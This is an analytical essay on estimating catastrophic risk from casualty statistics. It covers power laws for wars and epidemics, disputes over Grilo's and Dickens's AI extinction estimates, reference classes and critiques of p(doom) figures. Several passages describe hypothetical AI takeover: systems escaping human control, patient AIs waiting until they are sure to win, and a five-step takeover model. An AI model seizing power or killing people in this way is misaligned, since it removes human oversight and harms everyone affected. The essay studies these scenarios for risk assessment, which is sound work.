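They also changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, repeating this 10,000 times, and the tail parameter always stayed above 1. A 20% change is small for data like these, since their own estimates for the Spanish flu range from 17 million to 100 million. But they report the same result using all the low estimates or all the high ones, so the rough death tolls are probably not the main weakness. The bigger weaknesses are the small number of large epidemics and the assumption that a plague in ancient Athens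 and a modern flu come from the same distribution.

None of this shows how often AI disasters will begin, because a survival exponent describes only how far a disaster is likely to grow once it has begun. But this evidence does affect how reassuring it is that AI has killed few people so far. Cirillo and Taleb warn against comparing infectious diseases, which multiply, with car accidents or falls from ladders, which don't. A low death toll is real evidence of safety if AI can harm people only in the way that a faulty machine does, but much weaker evidence if the harm can spread by copying, as Steinhardt fears. When Cirillo and Taleb finished their paper in April 2020, they put the death toll of COVID-19 at 133,500, too low for it to count among the large epidemics in their fit, but it went on to kill millions.

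## The view that AI outcomes follow a different pattern

Grilo and Steinhardt both estimate the risk of large catastrophes by extending a curve from smaller ones, though they disagree about how fast the curve falls. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) ranks AI as the most important source of existential risk and doubts that this method works for it. When Grilo questioned his numbers, Dickens replied that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would probably kill either everyone or no one. If he is right, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could be less likely than one that kills everyone.

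### Why there might be no middle

Dickens's reason is that power laws typically come from combinations of exponentials. Suppose a war's death toll grows by a steady percentage for as long as the war lasts, and the war has the same chance of ending each month. Most wars then end while they are small, and a few last long enough to become enormous. If the toll grows at a rate g and wars end at a rate s, the chance that a war of size x₀ reaches at least size x is

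S(x) = (x/x₀)^(−s/g)

This is a power law with a survival exponent of s/g, so an exponent of 0.6 means wars end at 60% of the rate at which they grow. Dickens thinks something like this might describe battle deaths, but not AI outcomes.

He doesn't spell out why AI would be different, but one possible reason is that the formula works only if s stays the same as the event grows. Wars end when armies run out of soldiers or governments make peace, and epidemics end when too few people are left to infect. Neither limit obviously applies to an AI system beyond human control. If s falls to zero once control is lost, every event that gets that far continues until nobody is left, while those that people stop earlier may kill hardly anyone.

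This is a decent argument that control of an AI system is all or nothing, but a weaker argument that deaths would be. An AI that had taken power might not need to kill everyone, since keeping some people alive would use a tiny fraction of its resources. Some people who take seriously the risk of a violent takeover expect one to kill billions but leave survivors. A system could also try to take over too early and fail after killing a great many people. A patient AI would avoid that by waiting until it was sure to win, but to rule out failed attempts, every earlier and weaker system would also have to be patient and good at judging its chances.

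Dickens is not certain of the all-or-nothing picture either. He calls it his "plurality model", meaning only that he gives it more probability than any other single model. He can imagine AI killing about a tenth of humanity, for example if a country put an autonomous system in charge of its nuclear weapons and the system attacked several cities. He put the chance of a catastrophe of that size in the next ten years at around one in a thousand.

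### Grilo's test

Dickens had offered two off-the-cuff estimates: a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. (His own figure was below one in a million.) He then asked what 6% would imply about smaller catastrophes if AI deaths followed the same power law as battle deaths. Using an exponent of 1.60, he calculated the chance that an event becomes ten times larger and divided 6% by it:

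0.1^1.60 = 0.0251

0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39

A 6% chance that everyone dies would therefore imply a 239% chance that at least a tenth of humanity does, which is impossible. Dickens answered that superintelligent AI doesn't follow a power law. He didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he could have, because 1.60 appears to be the density exponent rather than the survival exponent:

0.1^0.60 = 0.251

0.06 / 0.251 = 0.239

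The implied chance is 24%.

In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) give 1.60 as the average for war studies. They call it low because most empirical power laws have values between 2 and 3, the normal range for density exponents. Grilo called it a "tail index", which many statisticians use to mean the survival exponent, and this may be how the mistake arose.

The war data show that the 1.53 Clauset and colleagues give for large interstate wars is not a survival exponent. If it were, the expected number of wars as deadly as the Second World War among the 51 in that fit would be about 0.0004, rather than 0.8. The average war among them would also have killed about 20,000 people in battle, but the Second World War alone adds about 325,000 to the average. In an earlier paper on war, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb cover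 565 conflicts over two thousand years and find a tail so heavy that the average could at first glance be infinite. An average is infinite only when the survival exponent is 1 or less, as it is in González-Val's fits.

The corrected test no longer refutes Dickens, but its results still differ from his estimates. Of the 24%, 6 percentage points are extinction and the other 18 are catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Dickens puts the probability of those non-extinction catastrophes at about 0.1%, or 180 times lower. Under the power law, about a quarter of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone, compared with about 98% under Dickens's numbers. He therefore needs a good reason to think that AI catastrophes this large almost always kill everyone. Combining his 0.1% with the power law would give an extinction risk of about 0.03%.

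Grilo could also bring back the contradiction by using a curve that bends downwards, since he told Dickens that a power law probably overestimates the risk of extinction. The test gives an impossible answer whenever fewer than 6% of the catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity kill everyone. Grilo's median estimates for war imply a share of about two in a million. But this version of the test depends entirely on the bend, and the evidence for the bend is poor even for wars.

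Grilo estimated a 0.004% chance of extinction by AI malfunction before 2100 by fitting a power law to predictions about small AI catastrophes on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Dickens objected that even for someone 99% confident in that model, most of the estimated extinction risk should come from other models. If the remaining 1% goes to a model with a 30% risk, that model contributes 0.3%, or 75 times Grilo's figure. Grilo rejects this kind of averaging across models when the alternatives are curves fitted to the same few wars, but it is harder to reject here because Dickens's alternative is a different account of how a catastrophe would happen.

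### Why there have been no smaller versions

People had argued about a similar test several years earlier, in an online discussion of Ord's estimates early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Ord gives 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and another 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. One participant asked why, if each danger had a 3% chance of causing extinction, versions that kill 10% of people did not happen much more often.

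The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he did expect small engineered pandemics, but only after effective genetic engineering became widespread. Their absence so far was therefore not much evidence.

The numbers support Ngo even without this point about timing. With a survival exponent of 0.6, a 3% chance of extinction per century implies only about a 12% chance per century of losing at least a tenth of humanity. Engineered pandemics that killed at least 8 million people would happen about twice a century, so a couple of decades without one would not be surprising.

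Ngo's reply also applies to AI, since a safe record from the years when AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe is little evidence about the years when they are strong enough. But it leads to a different prediction from Dickens's. If small disasters usually come first, each year of powerful AI without one should lower a high estimate of extinction risk at least a little. If Dickens is right, small disasters are unlikely ever to come, so their absence would be almost no reason to lower the estimate.

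Another participant came closer to Dickens's view. He distinguished dangers that have common small versions, such as natural pandemics, from those that don't, such as a physics experiment that ignites the atmosphere. He put AI in the second group because a system with the means and motive to kill 10% of humanity could probably kill everyone. He had first made a more general claim, that killing 10% should usually be less likely than killing 100%. He gave the example of asteroids, since only a narrow range of sizes would kill about a tenth of humanity, while anything above a certain size would kill everyone.

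Ord's figures count against this. The chance per century that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits Earth is about 1 in 6,000, against 1 in 1.5 million for a larger one. The smaller asteroids are 250 times as likely to hit, which can easily make up for the narrow range of sizes. The participant withdrew the general claim. Greater numbers could also make up for a narrow range in the case of AI. Weaker systems come earlier than the most capable ones and will probably be more numerous, so even if few of them are dangerous in the partial way, they have more chances to cause a disaster.

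### Counting extinctions instead of deaths

If AI either kills everyone or doesn't, a forecaster needs to know how often comparable events ended in extinction, rather than the curve of death tolls. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects these frequencies for AI that is generally more capable than humans. The table gives his estimates of extinction risk over 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
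|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Defective products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

For known threats, Freitas-Groff combines the annual risks of events such as asteroid impacts, supernovae and nuclear war. The highest of these risks comes from fitting a power law to bioterrorist attacks, so even this category relies partly on casualty statistics. He expects the average to be too low for AI, because accidents rarely kill everyone, while something pursuing a goal might.

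The species estimates start from the loss of about half of all large animal species after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the half by eight gives about 6% for the arrival of a typical great ape. Dividing it instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

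These extinctions took thousands of years, so he had to decide how much could happen in 50. He gives equal weight to two answers. Measured by the calendar, humans caused practically no extinctions in their first 50 years, so the estimate is zero. Measured by computation, he expects AI to do as much thinking in 50 years as all humans had done by the time the animals disappeared, so the full figure applies. The 6.7% is therefore partly a compromise between two very different guesses about speed. (Elsewhere in the document he gives 8.2% for the same average, and he describes the whole exercise as rough.)

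For inventions, he went through a historical list and picked out those that might reasonably have seemed capable of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. None of them did. He starts from a standard prior for an unknown frequency, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which treats a frequency and its opposite alike. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

1 / (2 + 2n)

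Counting nine broad categories of invention gives an estimate of 5%, while counting about 80 inventions separately gives 0.6%. The estimate also depends on the prior. If he had started by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the nine categories would have given 9%. He thinks this class should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since it ignores everything else known about human survival. But the record of safe inventions is too short to exclude much higher risks. Even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all.

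Of the work covered here, Freitas-Groff's analysis of AI systems to date as a reference class comes closest to fitting a curve to deaths caused by AI. He used a database of AI incidents, but found at most a few dozen in which people died. None of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. Several gave zero probability of 8 billion deaths, while the heaviest-tailed gave about one in 10,000 a year. He concludes that this class is uninformative about extinction, which seems right.

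He combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Dickens's estimate of 30% is above that range, but it isn't limited to extinction by a particular date.

The average for displaced species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats, which invites the objection that forecasters can pick whichever reference class gives the answer they already believe. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a new class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise at least shows what a high or low estimate depends on. People who think AI resembles the arrival of humans among other animals, as Steinhardt does, should be more worried than people who compare it with asteroids.

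That is useful, but the same choice comes up again inside each class. Before any adjustment for time, the species estimate is 50% if AI resembles humans in particular and 0.1% if it resembles primates in general. Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement, giving the most to displaced species and the next most to known threats. Someone with different intuitions could use his data to defend almost any number in his range.

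The species data also fit badly with the idea that AI would kill everyone or no one. Freitas-Groff cites a projection that 16% of mammal species will die out within a century, and an average fall of 69% in monitored wildlife populations since 1970. Humans have taken over a large part of the planet, but so far they have greatly reduced many species without wiping them out. His estimates for AI have the same pattern. On average, he expects it to control between 16% and 26% of the resources now available to people, which is far higher than his average risk of extinction.

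## The view that no extrapolation can support a number

Freitas-Groff's reference classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction from AI by 2070, depending mostly on which comparison a forecaster finds convincing. To some critics, a range like that shows that nobody has a method for estimating the risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to disregard all such estimates. Their main targets are high estimates, but if they are right, Grilo's 1 in 16 trillion for war is no better founded than Dickens's 30% for AI.

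### Nothing to count and no theory to apply

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can also use looser comparisons. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. But the two think human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

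This objection is clearly right about casualty records. A list of wars or industrial accidents contains no information about how soon AI will surpass people or whether it will obey them. At most, it might help estimate how far a disaster spreads once it has begun. The objection is weaker against animal extinctions, which are at least some evidence about what happens after a more capable species arrives.

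A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroids as an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Because the frequency of impacts depends on their energy in a regular way, astronomers can extrapolate to impacts far larger than any they have seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests give a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject extrapolation only where no theory shows that the pattern continues beyond the observed cases.

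Theories of AI catastrophe are nowhere near that good. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model in which catastrophe happens only if four layers of protection all fail. Someone with no idea how reliable the layers are might give each a 50% chance of working, which makes the risk 0.5^4, or 6.25%. But two of the layers are alignment (giving the AI acceptable goals) and oversight (keeping it in check), and aligning an AI is one way of keeping it in check. If alignment has failed, oversight has lost one of its methods, so its chance of working should be below 50%. If that chance is 25%, for example, the risk rises to 9.4%. The precise-looking 6.25% came from how the model happened to divide up the problem.

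### How far a curve can stretch

Extrapolation is very fragile even for terrorism, which has far better data than AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal starts from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls follow a power law over about three orders of magnitude, from a few deaths to a few thousand. Extending the power law over seven more orders of magnitude, to the whole of humanity, gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years.

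titotal calculates this figure only to advise readers not to take it very seriously. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times lower. Over seven orders of magnitude, that takes an average survival exponent of only about 1.8 instead of 1.4. The slope also changed during the 50 years, with exponents from 1.5 to 3. If those are density exponents, as is usual, the chance that an attack at the top of the data would be ten million times larger ranges from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 trillion.

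Relative to the range of the data he fitted, Grilo's extrapolation for wars reaches about as far as titotal's. It looks much safer because the worst year in Grilo's data is only about 2.5 orders of magnitude short of extinction, but the 20 or so years he fitted span just one order of magnitude.

A reader of Grilo's study suggested trying the same method on deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. Grilo guessed that no year had seen as many as 800, or one ten-millionth of humanity. A curve fitted to such numbers would put the chance of an impact that kills a billion people far below Ord's 1 in 6,000 per century for a strike by an asteroid one to ten kilometres across. The reader concluded that either the method gives bad priors or people often have good reasons to revise tiny priors by a very large amount. Grilo replied that asteroid deaths are too far from extinction for his method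 to be reliable. He also cited a physical model that puts the risk of *extinction* from asteroids and comets at about 2 in a trillion per century, so a tiny prior would be roughly correct. But the reader had asked about a billion deaths, and the method fails on that question, while astronomers have a usable estimate because they counted impacts rather than deaths.

### Whether a track record could expose bad estimates

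A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory might still ask to be trusted because of earlier successes. AI as Normal Technology uses a thought experiment to argue against this. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates any risk smaller than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question is how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

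Telling the two forecasters apart takes about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the second forecaster loses about 0.01 points on each of those, so the average gap over all events is about 0.0001. Luck moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.3, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. The gap is even smaller under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, so the comparison takes about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

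This claim is too strong. The numbers are huge because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same 1,500 questions about events with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster would get the better score about 95% of the time. A simpler test is to ask someone about 300 unrelated disasters. If they give each a 1% chance and none happens, they were either too pessimistic or unlucky, since there would be only about a 5% chance of that if their forecasts were accurate.

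There aren't 300 unrelated disasters that resemble an AI takeover, and a good record on floods or epidemics wouldn't show that a forecaster understands AI. Checking smaller probabilities also takes many more questions, such as 30,000 for someone who says 1 in 10,000. So the argument about track records is sound, but it depends mainly on the lack of a reference class.

Scoring rules also cause a problem when a forecaster's honest answer is a range, say from one in a million to 1%. The usual rules reward reporting the mean of that range, which depends mostly on its highest values. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes.

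### The same wars, 20 billion times apart

Grilo's war data show how much can depend on that choice. He ranked his curves by how well they fitted the deadliest years, then combined their estimates of annual extinction risk in several ways.

| Best-fitting curves included | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.09 × 10^−14 | 0 |
| 34 | 0 | 0.0006% | 0 |
| 100 | 6.36 × 10^−14 | 0.132% | 0 |

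With a hundred curves, the mean estimate is about 20 billion times the median estimate. Over the 77 years to 2100, the mean implies about a 10% chance that a war kills everyone, and the median about 5 in a trillion. Clare had suggested the geometric mean, but it is always zero, because it involves multiplying the estimates together and the best-fitting curve gives exactly zero.

A few curves with very fat tails produce almost all of the mean. The hundred estimates add up to 13.2 percentage points, and one curve can contribute up to 2.95 of them. That maximum annual risk comes from Grilo's comments under his post and assumes that half of a war's victims are combatants. Across all his assumptions, the comments give a maximum of 8.84%. The post gives 15.7%, which can't be right, because Grilo multiplies every estimate by the 10% chance that a year falls in the tail, so none can exceed 10%. The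 median would be the same if the curve with the fattest tail gave 0.01%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to the mean. Suppose there are ten possible curves, each with a 10% chance of being right, and too few data to tell them apart. The chance of extinction is then

P(extinction) = Σ P(curve i is right) × P(extinction if curve i is right)

With equal weights, this is the mean. Grilo objected that outliers can change it a lot. Greenblatt answered that they should, because in problems like this one the risk comes from the outliers.

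Grilo accepted some of this in theory, since the curves can't all be right, but he thinks the median works better in practice. Medians have been more accurate than means on Metaculus questions. Samotsvety, a highly regarded group of forecasters, has dropped its highest and lowest forecasts and taken the geometric mean of the rest. Grilo also objects that low estimates barely affect the mean. If seven forecasts run from 10% down to one in ten million, each a tenth of the one before, their mean is 1.59%, and it would hardly change if the lowest four were zero.

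The same argument has come up over AI. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. One commenter on the paper at the Effective Altruism Forum called the geometric mean of odds a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though with exceptions. Another had asked what it would mean to average over possible *worlds* that way.

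Grilo's comparison is flawed because his curves are rival hypotheses about the same 20 years, whereas Metaculus forecasters know different things and make different mistakes. A median protects against the occasional wild guess by a forecaster, but Greenblatt's formula is the right one for rival hypotheses.

Equal weights are much harder to defend, because the curves are simply those that SciPy's developers had programmed. The curve with the fattest tail gives an absurd annual extinction risk of 2.95%. Only one year in ten falls in the tail, so about 30% of tail years should end in extinction. Yet by Grilo's own assumptions, there are 20 tail years on record, and in none of them did even half a per cent of humanity die. If the curve were right, the chance of 20 tail years passing without extinction would be about one in a thousand.

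So Grilo has good reason to distrust the highest estimates in the range. But discarding the curves with the fattest tails doesn't justify his median, because even a small weight on the power law keeps the risk far above it.

### What a good fit cannot show

Aaron Clauset, who has worked on the statistics of conflict for about 20 years, made the more basic objection to Grilo that a high R², the share of variation that a curve explains, doesn't indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data. Grilo's results support this. By his count, five of the curves that explained at least 99.7% of the variation implied an annual extinction risk above 1%.

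Clauset also warned against reading much into a downward bend at the top of the data. The largest events are few, so chance affects that part of the curve most, and even data from a true power law often seem to drop off at the end. Extreme value theory, which Grilo used to support a curve with a maximum, doesn't solve this. Its predictions hold only as the number of wars approaches infinity, and nobody can tell how close the record is to that limit. Grilo replied that an apparent bend is still some evidence of a thinner tail. It is, but with 20 points the evidence is weak, and his conclusion needs a strong bend.

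Clauset recommended starting with the tests in his paper with Shalizi and Newman. For each type of curve, the analyst first tries many minimum sizes and keeps the one above which the curve and the data differ least. The analyst then chooses the parameters that make the observed wars most probable. To check the result, a computer draws thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted curve and measures how much each one differs from its own best fit. The analyst rejects the curve if the real data differ from it more than nine in ten of the artificial sets differ from theirs.

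Several types of curve may fit the record well enough to keep. Clauset would keep them all and refit them to many random resamples of the record (bootstrapping). The refitted curves give a range of plausible parameters, from which the analyst can calculate a distribution of probabilities for a war of any given size.

Clauset thought this would take some work, and Grilo didn't attempt it for his war study. It would probably eliminate the most absurd curves, but it might not narrow the answer very much, since those tests ruled out neither the power law nor the lognormal, which can give very different probabilities of extinction. It would also support Greenblatt's position on averages, because combining the remaining curves into one probability means taking a weighted mean.

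Clauset said Grilo's calculations are "fun, but they are not science". He thought they might be useful as thought experiments, but that nobody should believe the estimates are accurate. Grilo replied that Clauset had himself estimated, in *Science Advances*, how long it might take for a war to kill a billion people in battle. That is a fair reply, because Clauset was also extrapolating, to a war with about 60 times the battle deaths of the Second World War.

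### Priors that evidence can hardly move

Clare objected to how small Grilo's number is, because a prior that low would overwhelm almost any evidence. A rule of probability supports this objection. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average, so someone who starts at a probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher probability q. Starting from 5 in a trillion, the chance of ever coming to believe in a 1% risk is at most one in two billion. Anyone who holds this prior must therefore be almost certain that no discovery about engineered viruses or autonomous weapons will ever make 1% look reasonable, and hardly anyone could honestly claim to be that certain.

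Grilo replied that limits of this kind, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed, apply to a person's best guess, whereas his figure is only a prior. This answers the objection, but the main lesson he drew from the study was that people need extraordinary evidence to expect an extinction-level AI war, and that follows only if they should update from his figure. He still sees "some merit" in using it as a starting point, but then Clare's objection applies again.

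He also said that any fundamental flaw in his method would probably affect Clare's too, so it would make no sense to just lower Clare's estimate a little. Because the curves differ so widely, he would instead move towards "greater cluelessness", a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Another reader was uneasy about treating Grilo's figure of one in 16 trillion like the odds of a lottery. A fair coin has about the same chance of landing heads 44 times in a row. But the coin's odds are known, while Grilo's figure is very uncertain, and a single probability doesn't show that difference.

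Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, instead of a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who looked only at the visible sides might give a probability of 1/3, which doesn't show how much they don't know.

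For AI, a probability of 25% could mean that the evidence is 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, or that 0.1% is for, 0.3% is against and the remaining 99.6% is ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Stating the ignorance separately is a more honest way to describe what forecasters know about AI, and probably about enormous wars too. But a Belief near zero and a Plausibility near one help a government very little in deciding what to spend.

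### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor still held their view in April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, they predict that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities", and recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they contrast AI risk estimates with the actuarial data behind insurance prices.

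titotal's view has changed more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* ends by calling such estimates uninformative. By June 2026, titotal was using the optimiser's curse to argue that the highest ones are also far too high. In the model behind that argument, the true risks of 100 threats follow a power law, and the threat that looks worst is typically about 60,000 times less likely than it seems. titotal admits that nobody knows how the true risks are distributed, and chose a power law partly because wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow one. A critic of stretching power laws to extinction has ended up relying on a power law to correct the estimates.

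Several readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that governments can't avoid judging how likely a danger is. Preparing for one danger often means preparing less for another, and any choice between them implies a view about the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. One reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk were high.

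They in effect put the burden of proof on the people who want to restrict AI, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. That is a respectable political principle, but governments that follow it will act as if the risk is low until somebody shows otherwise, even if it is high.

The uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about a probability they say nobody can estimate. In the 2025 essay, they call their prediction "the median outcome" and base it on earlier technologies, so they are giving a rough probability based on a reference class. They may well have chosen the right reference class, but they can't defend that choice by arguing that AI has no reference class.

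One reader offered the critics a better argument, that AI has no obvious case of "doing nothing" for a probability to describe. The risk from an asteroid is well defined because we can imagine doing nothing about it. But AI exists only because people build it, and getting a system to do what its makers want is part of making a product. An estimate of AI risk is therefore useful only if it specifies which precautions it assumes, and many estimates don't.

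The best reply to the critics is that even a rough number exposes the assumptions behind it. One reader, who put the risk of extinction at perhaps 1 in 10,000, divided an AI takeover into five steps:

- People build AI with general human-level abilities (95%).
- They build powerful agents before making them safe becomes easy (65%).
- Some of those agents turn out to have the wrong goals (20%).
- Such agents are able to take over (50%).
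- No well-behaved AI stops them (15%).

These multiply to about 1%. A second reader then challenged the steps one at a time. Raising both the 20% and the 15% to 50% gives nearly 8%. The steps also show that the reader who gave 1 in 10,000 had divided the 1% by a further 100, mainly out of a general distrust of apocalyptic predictions. That distrust lowered the estimate more than any single step did.

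Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every p(doom) as a degree of belief, which only has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs. People can fail to meet even that requirement. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%, and says that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already higher than one in a million. The mistake would be much harder to spot if the same person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying".

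## Whether new technology changes how deadly events are

The wars and epidemics in the casualty records happened before anyone had AI. Using them to forecast an AI catastrophe assumes that the process that produces catastrophes doesn't change over time, which is called stationarity. New technology could violate this assumption in three ways. Catastrophes could become more frequent, a typical one could become deadlier, or the worst possible one could become worse while ordinary ones don't change. The first two changes should be detectable in death tolls within a few decades, but a rise in the maximum could go undetected for much longer.

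### A change that leaves no trace

Suppose a war that kills at least 10,000 people breaks out every four years, and death tolls follow a power law with a survival exponent of 0.6. No war can kill more than 20 million, because armies lack the means. Then someone invents a weapon that raises the limit to 8 billion. The chance that any given war now passes the old limit is

(20,000,000 / 10,000)^(−0.6) ≈ 1%

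About 19 of these wars break out over the next 75 years, and there is an 82% chance that none of them kills more than 20 million people. A historian comparing death tolls before and after the invention would then probably see no sign of its effect, even though the expected death toll of a war has risen from about 500,000 to about 5.7 million. If wars had instead become twice as frequent, about 38 would break out rather than 19, and the historian would probably notice.

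Conversely, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) argue in *On the Decline of War* that the record would look just as it does now if wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become almost impossible after 1945, because no war since then has come close to that size. They also point out that a long record can hide a recent change. If someone tosses a fair coin 500 times and then a coin with a 30% chance of heads 65 times, a test of all 565 tosses together will probably not detect the bias. They chose these numbers because Cirillo and Taleb had tested 565 conflicts as a single series.

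### One unchanging process since 1823

War provides the best evidence of such changes, because researchers have fairly consistent counts of battle deaths covering two centuries. In 2018, Clauset tested whether the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 could all have come from one stationary process. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as a quarter of them did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years.

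To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which wars began but drawing each war's death toll at random from the whole list. Of these simulations, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. He therefore could not reject the idea that nothing had changed. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for at least another century before he could.

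The 62% figure favors that idea because it counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the 180 years. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the whole period, five or fewer would have begun after 1939 only about 10% of the time, which is weak evidence of a change. Spagat and van Weezel make a related objection to the test. They argue that if another hundred peaceful years would be enough to reject stationarity, fifty would already count fairly strongly against it, and that there is no date on which it switches from true to false.

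Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports that Clauset's median wait for a war that kills a billion people in battle is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that the war comes in under 400 years and a 95% chance that it comes within 11,000. These figures don't quite fit together, because if the annual chance is constant, a median wait of 1,339 years implies at least a 15% chance of such a war within 400 years, even when the annual chance is unknown. The range therefore probably describes uncertainty about the average wait, and reading the 5% as the risk over the next four centuries would understate that risk.

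Clauset told Nautilus that "No one should use the likelihood of these events as predictions". He made the calculation to find out how far back the stable pattern could go. If the same process had produced wars for most of human history, a billion-death war should probably have happened already, so he infers that the process must have changed more than 200 years ago. Part of the reason no such war happened is that fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800. But if the process changed before, it could change again, and anyone forecasting 1,339 years ahead has to assume it won't.

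### The shift after the French Revolution

Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) found evidence of an earlier change in *Testing Clausewitz*, a study of 118 wars between 1495 and 1997 that involved at least one major power. Among wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, the survival exponent was 0.65 before 1789 and 0.35 afterwards, so the chance that such a war would become ten times deadlier rose from 22% to 45%. In their list, two of the 53 wars that reached 10,000 battle deaths before 1789 also reached a million, compared with five of the 19 after 1789.

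A gap this large between the two exponents would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. The three researchers chose 1789 because the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, had argued that the French Revolution made war the business of whole peoples. They then compared the wars in the 75 years before and after other dates, and only dates from 1780 to 1790 passed the usual 95% threshold. This second test is weaker evidence, because when several centuries of dates are tried, there is a fair chance that one will pass by luck.

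They explain the shift by mobilisation. Governments that could appeal to national loyalty could raise mass armies, and each new army made it easier for the enemy to recruit a bigger one. In their model, a country's army grows at a rate proportional to

(S₁/N₁)^b × (S₂/N₂)^c

S₁/N₁ is the share of the country's own population under arms, and S₂/N₂ is the enemy's share. If war can break out at any moment during the build-up, and kills in proportion to the number of soldiers, death tolls follow a power law with a survival exponent of b + c − 1. So b + c must have fallen from 1.65 to 1.35. Since the shares are less than 1, a lower exponent means faster growth. With 1% of each population under arms, and everything else equal, armies would grow about four times as fast after 1789 as before.

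Cederman and colleagues tested two other explanations, better weapons and larger populations. They divided each war's battle deaths by world GDP per head, as a measure of technology, and separately by world population. The break remained both times. GDP per head is a crude measure of weapons, but the timing also supports their view, since historians usually date industry's effect on warfare to the late nineteenth century.

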